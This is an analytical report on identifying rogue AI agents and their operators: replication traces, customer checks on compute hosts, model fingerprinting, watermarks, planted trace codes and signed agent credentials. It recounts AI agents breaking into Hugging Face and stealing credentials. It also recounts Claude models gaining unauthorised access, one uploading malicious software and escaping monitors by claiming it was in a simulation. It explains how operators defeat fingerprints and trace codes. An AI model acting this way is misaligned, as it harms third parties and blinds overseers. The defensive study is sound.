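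Even visible traffic is poor evidence that an agent is rogue. Bollinger and colleagues concede that so many developers use model services that only traffic in unusual amounts or at unusual times stands out. There are also more places to watch than "a small number of providers" suggests. Canale and Soulis's catalogue has 184 entries, including 29 for platforms that host open-weight models and 25 for aggregators, which resell access to many models through one address. Anyone can add another address by setting up a relay, a server that passes requests on to a model service.

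Inference traffic is much more informative when it comes from a device with a known purpose. A programmer's laptop might contact a model service for many reasons, but a TV box or heating controller usually doesn't need to, so its owner would have good reason to investigate if it did. The contact still wouldn't show whether a criminal was directing the agent.

### Traces of spreading

An agent that copies itself has to move or download its weights, start the model on a new machine and find the next target. Transferring the weights involves the most data. In the replication experiments, the transfers came to about 119 gigabytes, and the agents used a variety of tools, so a defender could not rely on searching the logs for one program. The amount of data is harder to disguise, but a legitimate deployment can transfer even more, such as when a company puts the same model on ten new servers.

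The source and destination of a transfer are more informative than its size. A download from Hugging Face to a rented GPU is routine, but a small company's web server sending 119 gigabytes to a machine abroad that it has never contacted before is much harder to explain innocently. An agent can avoid making such a transfer by having the new machine download the weights itself, as some of the agents did. Smaller models are also less conspicuous. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, less than many video games.

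Once the weights have arrived, the agent has to start an inference server, the program that loads the model and answers requests. A host may then notice that an idle GPU has become busy. The cybersecurity director named sudden GPU use and unauthorised hardware as the most visible signs of an agent running its own model. To interpret either sign, the host has to know what the customer intended. Lawful customers also start new inference servers all the time, and outside scans miss servers that accept only local requests.

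An agent looking for more targets would probably have to scan, which means trying many addresses to learn which machines respond and what software they run. An internet provider can recognise a fast scan without reading any content, because one subscriber suddenly makes brief connections to thousands of machines. Ordinary malware and companies that count exposed AI servers also do this. The replication experiments did not test how noticeable an agent's search would be.

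An agent could attract less attention inside a company's network. The director expected a capable agent to map the security tools first, then run only programs administrators already use, such as the scanner Nmap, so that its traffic looked like an engineer's. The most visible signs would then be visits to systems nobody normally uses, or a sudden increase in new kinds of request. A security team could investigate these without deciding whether a person or an AI was responsible.

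Household devices are easier to judge because they do few things. A TV box normally contacts video services and its manufacturer. If several boxes were running one model together, they would have to exchange intermediate results for every token. Such steady traffic between homes would be unusual, although some video and file-sharing programs also connect homes directly. Another of the experts expected a spreading agent to look like a swarm of bots. That would help an internet provider find infected devices and perhaps quarantine them, but people have run botnets for decades, so it would not show that the agent was acting without a human operator.

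Many of these traces also occur together in lawful use. Any operator who sets up a second server will log in to it, transfer a large model and start using the GPU. Scanning for vulnerable machines from the new server soon afterwards would be more distinctive, since most customers don't rent GPUs to do that.

Someone also has to read the records in time. In the chain from Canada to India, each copy took about 54 minutes on average. If an agent kept up that pace and always found another target, a security team that checked its logs once a day could be almost 27 copies behind.

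### Checking who rents the computers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and several governments and researchers have proposed similar requirements for companies that rent out computers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a customer identification programme for US cloud companies and their foreign resellers. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024), these businesses would also have had to identify the beneficial owner of every account, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains that beneficial owners included anyone with at least a 25 per cent share.

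The US Commerce Department's "Know Your AI Customer" rule would have required hosts to keep a foreign customer's name, postal and email addresses, phone number, payment card or cryptocurrency wallet, and the internet address and time of every login. CDT, a US digital rights group, lists these records in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, where it objects to collecting so much data and to disclosing some of it without a court process. The National Law Review reports that hosts would have had to keep the identifying information for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

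Login times may be the most useful of these records for identifying rogue agents. If nobody has logged in to a server for a year and its GPU is still busy, the owner may well have forgotten it. Login times are one of the few routine records that help show whether anyone is controlling an agent, but they are weak evidence, because a well-built agent may need no logins and its operator may supervise it through the reports it emails.

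A verified name would also give an investigator someone to ask, and would make it harder for an agent to rent a server by itself, since the agent would need a person's identity. But an agent might use a stolen identity or pay someone to open the account. A person who rents a server under their real name, launches an agent on it and then destroys the login details would pass every check.

The checks also miss many customers. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) notes that foreign resellers generally do not track who their customers are, and that customers can switch quickly between rented machines. The checks don't cover privately owned computers, and on a hijacked server they identify the victim rather than the hijacker.

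The 2024 proposal does not appear to have become binding. Recent US rules have focused instead on China's access to advanced chips. A January 2026 Federal Register notice makes customer checks a condition of certain chip exports to China, to keep the buyer from giving prohibited parties remote access. In November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant change because the department had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity.

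The November rule took effect on the 19th, and the department is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may also need to know their customers' customers, because the rule covers services sold through intermediaries. A data centre's failure to provide enough information counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

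These checks could lead more hosts to keep good customer records, but the rule is aimed at far more computing power than a single agent needs. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units and an A100 for about 5,000, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s, while running Qwen3.6-27B takes one A100.

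Proposals for international rules tend to have the same gap, because their main purpose is to control the training of very large models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, for example, would verify only customers who exceed a computing threshold, a plan that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases on the customer checks used against money laundering. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have hosts report each customer's total computing twice a year, using this formula:

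**total computing = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of use × number of chips**

Hosts would probably have to share their figures, since a customer could otherwise stay below a limit by dividing the work among several companies. But a rogue agent on one GPU would already be below the limit, and a report every six months would be far too slow to catch a copy that can reproduce in an hour. Lowering the threshold to one GPU would cover such agents, but it would also cover the bookkeeper and everyone else who rents a single GPU for ordinary work.

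## Does recognising the model reveal who is running it?

Recognising the model behind an agent rarely reveals who is running it. With an open-weight model it hardly narrows the search, because anyone could have downloaded the same files. To find the operator, an investigator usually needs a record that links the agent's actions to an account, a machine or a person. Companies that run models for customers keep such records, but when an open-weight model runs on private hardware, the operator may have the only records.

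### Four things to identify

Suppose an agent sends a plumber forty reminders in one night about an invoice the plumber has already paid. An investigator might try to identify four things, and identifying one does not reveal the next.

| What to identify | Answer in the example | What the investigator still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen3.6 | Which of its many published versions |
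| Modified version | Qwen3.6-27B with its refusals removed | Which computer running that version sent the reminders |
| Running instance | The copy on one rented server | Who set it up and could stop it |
| Operator | A bookkeeper who changed jobs in March | Whether the bookkeeper still controls it |

If 5,000 people run the same version of a model, recognising that version only narrows the search to those 5,000. Finding the server is much more useful because the hosting company knows whose card pays for it, though the card may be stolen.

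Identifying an agent's operator does not establish which model it is running either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone can register an agent, let it earn a good reputation and then secretly swap its model. Its proposed identity system therefore treats the model's files, the agent's behaviour, its cryptographic key and the person who delegated authority to it as separate layers. The paper also says that nobody has a deterministic way to pick out one agent among thousands of structurally identical ones. Its remedy relies on credentials that an agent has to carry, whereas fingerprinting is for agents that carry none.

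### Recognising a model from its answers

To fingerprint a model from its outputs, an investigator starts with questions that different models tend to answer differently, such as how to continue an odd sentence or whether to help with a borderline request. The investigator puts the questions to every candidate model and stores the answers. The same questions then go to the unknown agent, and a program compares the two sets. In its simplest form, the result is a match score:

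**match score = matching answers ÷ questions asked**

If the plumber's agent matches 17 of 20 stored answers from Qwen3.6-27B and at most 9 from any other candidate, Qwen3.6-27B is the best guess, with a score of 0.85 against at most 0.45 for the others. A model's wording is partly random, so a practical test would repeat each question or compare the wording statistically.

Model recognition can be accurate when the list of candidates is short and complete. For example, the classifier that Pouryousef and colleagues trained on encrypted traffic nearly always picked the right model out of ten, but it did much worse in a related test with reworded prompts.

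An operator who holds the weights can change them as well as the prompts. Fine-tuning does this by training the model further on chosen examples. If a bookkeeper fine-tuned a model on ten years of office letters, its answers about invoices would probably change a lot and its answers about geography very little. The match score would fall, though the original family might still score highest. Removing a model's refusals would mostly change its answers to the borderline requests. Those changes could help to identify the modified version, but only if someone had stored that version's answers, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions.

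Compression stores each weight with fewer bits. This slightly shifts the probabilities of the next word, so the answer changes mainly where two words were almost equally likely. Light compression should damage a fingerprint less than heavy fine-tuning does.

Hidden instructions may be the most effective way to disguise a model without changing its weights. Instructions in the harness can make the model call itself Anna and discuss only invoices, so that it politely refuses all 20 of the investigator's questions. Many agents do not accept questions from strangers at all.

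Someone who can read the files on the server can do better by computing a hash, a short number derived from a file's entire contents. If the hash matches that of a published file, the two files are almost certainly identical. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned or compressed copy will not match the original. An outsider who receives emails from an agent cannot compute the hash, and a hash reported by the agent does not prove which model is running.

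### Marks that developers add

Fingerprinting relies on differences that arise by accident. A developer can also deliberately add a mark to a model's weights or to the text it produces.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe the most common kind of text mark, or watermark. Each time the model is about to produce a token, a program divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but a detector that can reconstruct the lists counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a text of *n* tokens with *g* green ones gets the score

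**z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)**

An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, the ones the watermark favours. A text with 130 has a z-score of about 4.2, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts. Paraphrasing the text with a second model destroys the pattern by replacing the tokens. Operators of open-weight models can avoid this kind of watermark even more easily, because it is added by the software that runs the model, and they can use software that leaves it out.

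A mark in the weights is harder to leave out. A developer might train a model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, so that anyone who knows the question can recognise the model. Fine-tuning may weaken the mark. Even a mark that survived would appear in every copy, so the plumber's agent and thousands of lawful agents would give the same peculiar answer. A developer could in principle put a different mark in each download, but it would then have to record who downloaded what, and anyone who reposted their copy would spread its mark to many users.

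Chocron and colleagues object that all of these methods read a signal coming out of the model, which can show at best which model produced a text. They argue that an investigator needs a signal that goes into the model and turns up in the account records of the company that ran it, because those records hold the link to a person.

### A distinctive text and a search of the logs

In the plumber's case, their protocol would begin with an authorised body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team.

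1. The authorised body replies to the agent with a message containing a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, and notes the time.
2. It sends the code and a short time window to the companies that run models for customers.
3. Each company searches the inputs of the sessions that were active in that window.
4. If a company finds the code, it has found the account. It can warn or suspend the customer, or disclose the customer's identity under legal process.

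The companies do not have to show anyone the sessions that don't match. If the agent cannot receive messages, the investigators have to plant the code where they expect it to go next, for example on a web page or in a file, and set an alarm for when something reads it. If they guess the agent's route wrong, they learn nothing, but the mistake does not incriminate anyone.

A random code works very well if the operator is not trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into conversations and server responses. But ordinary processing can remove a code before it reaches the model. When a second AI model extracted the useful content of web pages, the best codes each survived more than 60 per cent of the time.

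An operator who is hiding can rewrite everything before the model sees it, which destroys any exact code. For such cases, the researchers replaced the code with a combination of ordinary properties, such as an angry tone together with a certain topic. In the tests with conversations, they had a list of 30 properties. The investigators secretly draw a set *K* from the list, write messages that have those properties and ask the model company to look for them. If *F* is the set of properties that a classifier finds in a session, the session matches when

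**|F ∩ K| ≥ m**

which means that it contains at least *m* of the secret properties. The operator may know the whole list but does not know which ones to remove.

The researchers tested this on synthetic conversations, web pages and an agent doing hacking exercises. The table gives results for five secret properties.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | After general rephrasing | After rewriting aimed at the listed properties | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
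|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages withstood rewriting best because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text, so a rewriter tends to miss some of it. In short conversations, targeted rewriting defeated the method most of the time. With nine secret properties, it only lowered recovery from 100 to 84.7 per cent. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which a working agent would often need.

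An operator who knows the rule could instead discard every input that contains at least *m* properties from the full list. In separate tests with stricter settings, this meant discarding 45.9 per cent of ordinary web pages and 84.0 per cent of ordinary conversations, so a fraudster would lose most of the business to avoid being traced.

The false matches are a serious problem for the model company. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time window, an error rate of 1.5 per cent produces about 150 wrong candidates along with the right one. The stricter setting for conversations cuts this to about 20, but the method then finds only 79.0 per cent of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the output as a ranked list for people to review. They did not test the method on a real company's logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked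 ones, which may have made them easier to find.

A correct match identifies an account whose text contained the signal, but that account may not belong to the agent's operator. A security analyst who pasted the agent's mail into a chatbot within the time window would also match. If the agent was running on a stolen access key, the match would lead to the key's owner. If the account does belong to the bookkeeper, the company can write to its customer and ask about the reminders.

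### Where the protocol fails for private copies

The protocol covers open-weight models when a hosting company runs them. Chocron and colleagues name OpenRouter and Fireworks AI as examples, and either could search its logs just as OpenAI could. The protocol excludes agents whose operators run the model entirely on their own infrastructure.

The second step fails for those agents. The investigators can still send the plumber's agent a message containing a code, and the model will still read it. But the only record of that input is on the operator's server, if the harness keeps one, and the investigators cannot request it from an operator they have not identified. The developer that published the weights has no records to search. The agent in the hacking exercises also used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, but the researchers could find its marked sessions because they had the records themselves.

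A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be running privately, the harness may have deleted the code, or the right company may have declined to take part. The planted file can still help, since its alarm can record the time and the internet address of whatever read it. An address on a rented server leads to a hosting company with a customer record, but the address doesn't help if the agent works through someone else's machine.

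### What settled the source of the Hugging Face intrusion

In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, investigators found an operator without recognising the model. The company had unusually good evidence of the agent's behaviour. According to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from the logs of a code sandbox the agent had used.

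They could tell from this material that an autonomous system was at work, apparently one built on a harness for security research, but not which model it used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, left open whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, said that the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets and showed no interest in anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. This hint about the motive fits an agent looking for test answers, but it would also fit a rival researcher.

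Tracing the connections was difficult because the agents worked through other people's services. They used a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal as a relay. They also controlled the hijacked Hugging Face machines through a public Hugging Face dataset, which a script checked for new commands every five seconds.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI describes in its technical report how the two investigations then came together on 20 July, through three matches:

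- **Stolen credentials.** OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the theft.
- **The storage account.** The outside account, which belonged to a user of another company's service, also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **A server name.** Hugging Face had found the hostname of OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory, the program from which its test agents downloaded software packages.

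The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, since two different attackers could have stolen the same password. The password to the storage account was also weaker evidence because it was already public, so a stranger could have used it. The hostname was more specific because it identified a machine in OpenAI's research environment. All three matches together are unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI (2026) publicly confirmed the next day that its models were the source.

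The companies found the operator first and then learned from the operator which models were involved, so none of this evidence came from recognising a model. Fingerprinting would probably have failed. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it had never released, so no outsider had stored answers from it to compare. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running without its usual safeguards and would have answered some questions differently from the public version.

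OpenAI first announced that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, while Fortune (2026) reports that the company apparently did not know about the outside break-in until Hugging Face disclosed it. These accounts can both be true, because OpenAI's alert concerned its own network. OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff traced a scan of the research network to the same kind of test, and the response team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had correctly identified the running instances and their operator more than a week before the intrusion, but had not recognised how serious the activity was.

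OpenAI developed the models, ran them and operated the agents. Its role as operator mattered most for the identification, because it had its own servers and files to compare. If a company had been running GLM-5.2 privately and its agents had done the same thing, that company could have supplied the same three matches, while the model's developer, Z.ai, could have supplied none. If no operator had been paying attention, Hugging Face would have had only a hostname and a storage account, and would have had to ask the companies behind them for their records, probably through the police. Chocron and colleagues think such investigations work for individual cases but are too slow for large numbers of them.

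Hugging Face was also better placed than most victims to get this far. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that Hugging Face is an AI company that already used AI for its defence. It analysed the attack by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, after commercial models had refused to process the attack commands. If the intruder had also been using GLM-5.2, even a perfect fingerprint of the model would have matched both the attacker and the investigators.

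### What Anthropic's search missed

A company that has all the logs can still miss an incident in them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its records for cases where its Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. It used an AI agent to scan roughly 141,000 transcripts, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

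The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. It therefore missed the incident because it didn't cover those transcripts, rather than because it failed to recognise an attack. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, the outside group that was to investigate the incidents.

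Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring about the records it covered, although the review would have missed any transcript without those signs. The search covered tests, training and similar internal work, so it provides little evidence about what customers' agents have done.

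Outside investigators from METR had a similar problem at OpenAI. They had noted that the transcripts they received were incomplete, and they went back in mid-August to work with a fuller set.

Someone reading a transcript may still miss an incident. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which look for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true.

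## Could credentials single out the agents nobody vouches for?

Credentials could help single out rogue agents if nearly every lawful agent carried one and few rogue agents did, but so far only a few companies have begun to sign their agents' traffic. Websites would ask each agent to prove who is responsible for it, and investigators would concentrate on the agents that couldn't, rather than look for signs of guilt. The similar behavior of rogue and lawful agents would matter less, because the proof would come from the operator and not from the agent's conduct.

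### One signed request

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent needs order details from the website of a builders' merchant before it can send a reminder. Two published designs, used together, would cover most of the steps. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person can give an agent limited authority. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent can sign its web requests, using a scheme called Web Bot Auth.

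1. The bookkeeper's firm creates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own web domain.
2. The bookkeeper logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. The bookkeeper then signs a delegation token, a short digital document that links the two identities and lists what the agent may do, such as read orders until 31 December.
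3. When the agent contacts the merchant, its harness uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers the merchant's web address, the location of the public key and the time at which the signature expires.
4. The merchant's server fetches the public key and checks the signature, which only a holder of the private key could have made. It also checks that the delegation token is genuine, still valid and broad enough for this request.
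5. The merchant decides whether to answer, under its own rules.
6. To end the agent's authority, the bookkeeper cancels the token and the firm takes down the public key.

The last step can be slow because Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key at once. Websites keep a copy of each public key to save time, so a key the firm has taken down still works at each site until that site's copy expires. In the draft's example, that can take a day.

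Even a valid signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at a certain web address, according to Meunier and Major. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The delegation token fills part of this gap by showing that an account holder granted the agent specific powers at some point.

### Identifiers and attestation

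In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving every instance its own identifier, linked to information such as its safety documentation, its past incidents and the instances that created it. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), called such a bundle of information an agent card.

The links between instances could be especially useful. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. But this works only if the sub-agents carry identifiers, which a user could avoid by running the agents privately. The paper leaves the practical details for self-run agents to future work, so the scheme is least developed for the way many people use open-weight models.

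Attestation checks what is running behind an identity. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) compare an agent's current model, tools and standing instructions with the versions its organisation approved. They simulated a federation of eight organisations and tested 14 kinds of attack on five models. Attestation raised the share of attacks stopped from 0 to 100 per cent when an attacker swapped the model behind a valid certificate, and from 27 to 100 per cent when an attacker altered the agent's instructions.

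These perfect scores come from an easy setting. The simulation ran in one program that compared names and hashes directly, so no remote machine had to prove which model it was running. An operator who controls a private server could have it report the approved model while running another. Hardware that signs a record of the software it is running would make this harder, but the simulation didn't include any.

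The table sets out what each design can establish.

| Design | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which instance is acting, and what its record contains | Whether the record is accurate; who controls the instance now |
| Authenticated delegation | An account holder granted the agent certain powers until a certain date | Whether that person still supervises the agent |
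| Signed web request | The sender holds a key published at a certain web address | Who runs the agent; whether anyone authorised the request |
| Attestation | The model, tools and instructions match approved versions | Whether the instructions are truthful; whether anyone is in charge |

Even flawless attestation would not show which of the two identical scans of a ministry's network is covered by a contract. A delegation token from the ministry would, because it records the contract in a form that a machine can check. The best argument for credentials may be that they can record an agreement between people that no study of the agent could reveal.

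### Naming the human and identifying the AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of AI identity. Thin identity connects an AI's action to a responsible human. Thick identity picks out the AI itself as a lasting agent with coherent goals, so the law can reward or punish it directly.

Their opening story shows the difference. In 2030, a homeowner lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI calls because one of the AIs involved has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Thin identity would establish which person or company was behind that AI. Thick identity would establish whether the 17 copies were one agent or many, and which of them to hold to account.

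Thin identity would have saved the people who investigated the German wiki a good deal of work. If OpenAI's systems had signed every outgoing request, the wiki's moderator could have identified the company on the first day and asked it about the agents, though the signatures would not have shown that the agents were exceeding their limits.

Thick identity matters more when the responsible human can't control the AI, since fining an owner who has lost the password won't change what the agent does. Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a new kind of company owned by humans and run by AIs. Every official act would need the company's digital certificate. The company would hold the money and computing power its AIs need, so the AIs would have a reason to share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave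 like a single agent.

This is a prediction about how AIs would respond to incentives, and it may well be wrong. A-corps would also complicate the search for rogue instances. An A-corp's certificate would lead to a human owner, but AIs would run the company by design, so a valid certificate would be poor evidence that any human was supervising them.

### Adoption in late 2026

The evidence suggests that only a small share of agents carry credentials, though nobody seems to have published a figure. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs some of the requests from one of its agents and advises websites to keep relying mainly on older checks, such as internet addresses. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, the security company DataDome noticed that Meta had begun signing requests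 from its Muse agent around 12 October, without announcing it, but few of the requests carried a signature.

The checking side is further along, because a few companies handle traffic for many websites. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes how the company's service fetches a bot's public key and verifies the signature, so each website doesn't have to. Cloudflare, a similar company, publishes free software for verifying signatures.

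*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and that 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys. If ten agents share a key, a log entry can't show which of them acted, and cancelling the key stops all ten.

Official standards are at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, chartered a working group on Web Bot Auth in early 2026. The group's draft of 1 September may still change and expires in March 2027. The US standards agency, NIST, has published a concept paper on agent identity that doesn't include instructions for implementation. One of its centres began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards in April and found none that covered an agent's identity from creation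 to retirement. The standards were weakest on delegation through several steps, where one agent passes part of its authority to another.

A signature also often identifies a service rather than the person using it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that if a thousand customers share one company's shopping agent, a website sees only that company. One remedy is a hashed user ID, which stands for one customer without revealing a name and lets a website block a single abusive account. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that a coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF but has not named its members.

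### What 60 per cent coverage would achieve

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of lawful agents carry valid credentials and no rogue agent does. An investigator can set the signed agents aside, but the other 40 per cent of lawful agents remain in the unsigned group. The likelihood ratio of a missing credential is

**share of rogue agents without one ÷ share of lawful agents without one**

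or 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. The odds that an unsigned agent is rogue are therefore at most 2.5 times the odds for agents in general. If 100 agents in a million are rogue, the odds rise from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 4,000, and the investigator still has some 400,000 agents to look through.

The table shows the result for higher coverage. The last column assumes that half of the rogue agents also hold valid credentials, for example because they stole them or their owners obtained them before losing interest.

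| Lawful agents with credentials | Largest possible rise in the odds | Rogue to lawful among unsigned agents | The same, if half of the rogue agents are signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times | 1 to 4,000 | 1 to 8,000 |
| 90% | 10 times | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 2,000 |
| 99% | 100 times | 1 to 100 | 1 to 200 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 times | About even | 1 to 2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the last few per cent of adoption, which are also the hardest to get. If rogue agents were more likely than lawful ones to hold credentials, a missing credential would be slight evidence that an agent is lawful. That could happen if "rogue" includes abandoned agents, and if the careful firms that register everything also abandon a lot of software.

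Modest coverage is still somewhat useful when combined with other signals. In the million-agent example, only 0.9 per cent of the detector's alarms were correct. With 60 per cent coverage, if the detector examined only unsigned agents, it would raise 90 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones, so 2.2 per cent would be correct. This assumes that unsigned lawful agents are no more likely than signed ones to trigger it.

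Coverage among open-weight models could also be much lower than the 60 per cent average. Large companies can sign for all their customers at once, while someone with a home server has to set up keys alone. Suppose that 700,000 of a million lawful agents run on company services and 560,000 of those sign, but only 40,000 of the 300,000 self-run agents do. Overall coverage is then 60 per cent, but it is only about 13 per cent among self-run agents, so a missing signature there raises the odds that an agent is rogue by a factor of only 1.15.

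The calculation also assumes that someone has already separated agents from other visitors. A website's unsigned visitors include ordinary scripts and people using browsers. If lawful agents make up a tenth of a site's lawful visitors and 60 per cent of them sign, 94 per cent of lawful visitors are unsigned, and a missing signature raises the odds that a visitor is a rogue agent by about 6 per cent. Meunier and Major take the strictest view, that a website learns nothing about the sender of an unsigned request. That is right while signatures are rare, but it would become less accurate as more agents signed.

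Extending identifiers to all software would remove the ambiguity, but according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), this could be infeasible because traditional programs have no such identifiers. The paper presents services that only agents use as more promising. Such a service could refuse every unsigned request without turning away any people.

### Signed agents that are rogue anyway

A thief who copies a private key can sign as its owner until the owner notices and websites refresh their copies of the public key. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse its signature without having the key. The simplest permitted signature covers the website's address but not the page or the content of the request, so it would work for any request to that site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

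An agent that copies itself may also copy its credentials. In the replication experiments, each agent copied its harness along with the weights. If the harness's files include the private key, the new copy can sign requests just as the original does, and websites can't tell the two apart. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. A key locked inside a chip would stay behind when the agent moved, but the new copy might still send its requests through the old machine to have them signed.

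An operator who vouches for an agent and then stops supervising it is harder to guard against, because the credential remains valid. If the bookkeeper who supervised an agent changes jobs, the agent goes on signing its requests and passing every check. South and colleagues build their delegation tokens on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one service access to another, and note that its designers specifically wanted access to continue while the user was away.

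Expiry dates could turn this weakness into a useful test. If the bookkeeper had to log in every 90 days to renew the token, an abandoned agent would lose its authority within three months. A recent renewal would be one of the few signs that a person still remembered the agent. It would be a weak sign, because people tend to approve routine prompts without reading them, and many would probably automate the renewal.

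An operator can also lie. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, suggest that agents should declare their identity, the person they represent and their purpose with each request, much as browsers declare their names. Websites could then limit how often an agent makes requests instead of blocking it. A fraudster's agent would declare a harmless purpose, and if a website blocked its address, the fraudster could register another domain and start again. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed their system for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

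Some agents never present a credential because they pass for a person. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) warns public services that an agent working in a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. Companies with no illegal intent may also prefer their agents to pass for people. According to Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, Amazon's central complaint in its lawsuit against Perplexity is that Perplexity's Comet agent identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. An agent on a hijacked laptop could also use the owner's browser, where the owner is already logged in.

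Other agents are never asked for credentials. Someone may run an open-weight model at home to sort photographs or summarise medical letters, and that agent has no reason to contact a service that would ask. It would count as unsigned in any census, as would an uncontrolled agent that only occupied a forgotten server. Credentials can therefore help only when an agent deals with somebody else, though that is also when it can do the most harm.

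### The comparison with email

Email went through a similar change. Anyone could once send a message that appeared to come from a bank, because receiving servers had no reliable way to check the sender's address. Under the DKIM standard, the sender's mail server now signs each message with a private key, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key from the sender's domain records. Other standards let a domain's owner list its permitted servers and specify how receivers should handle messages that fail the checks. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring such measures from bulk senders.

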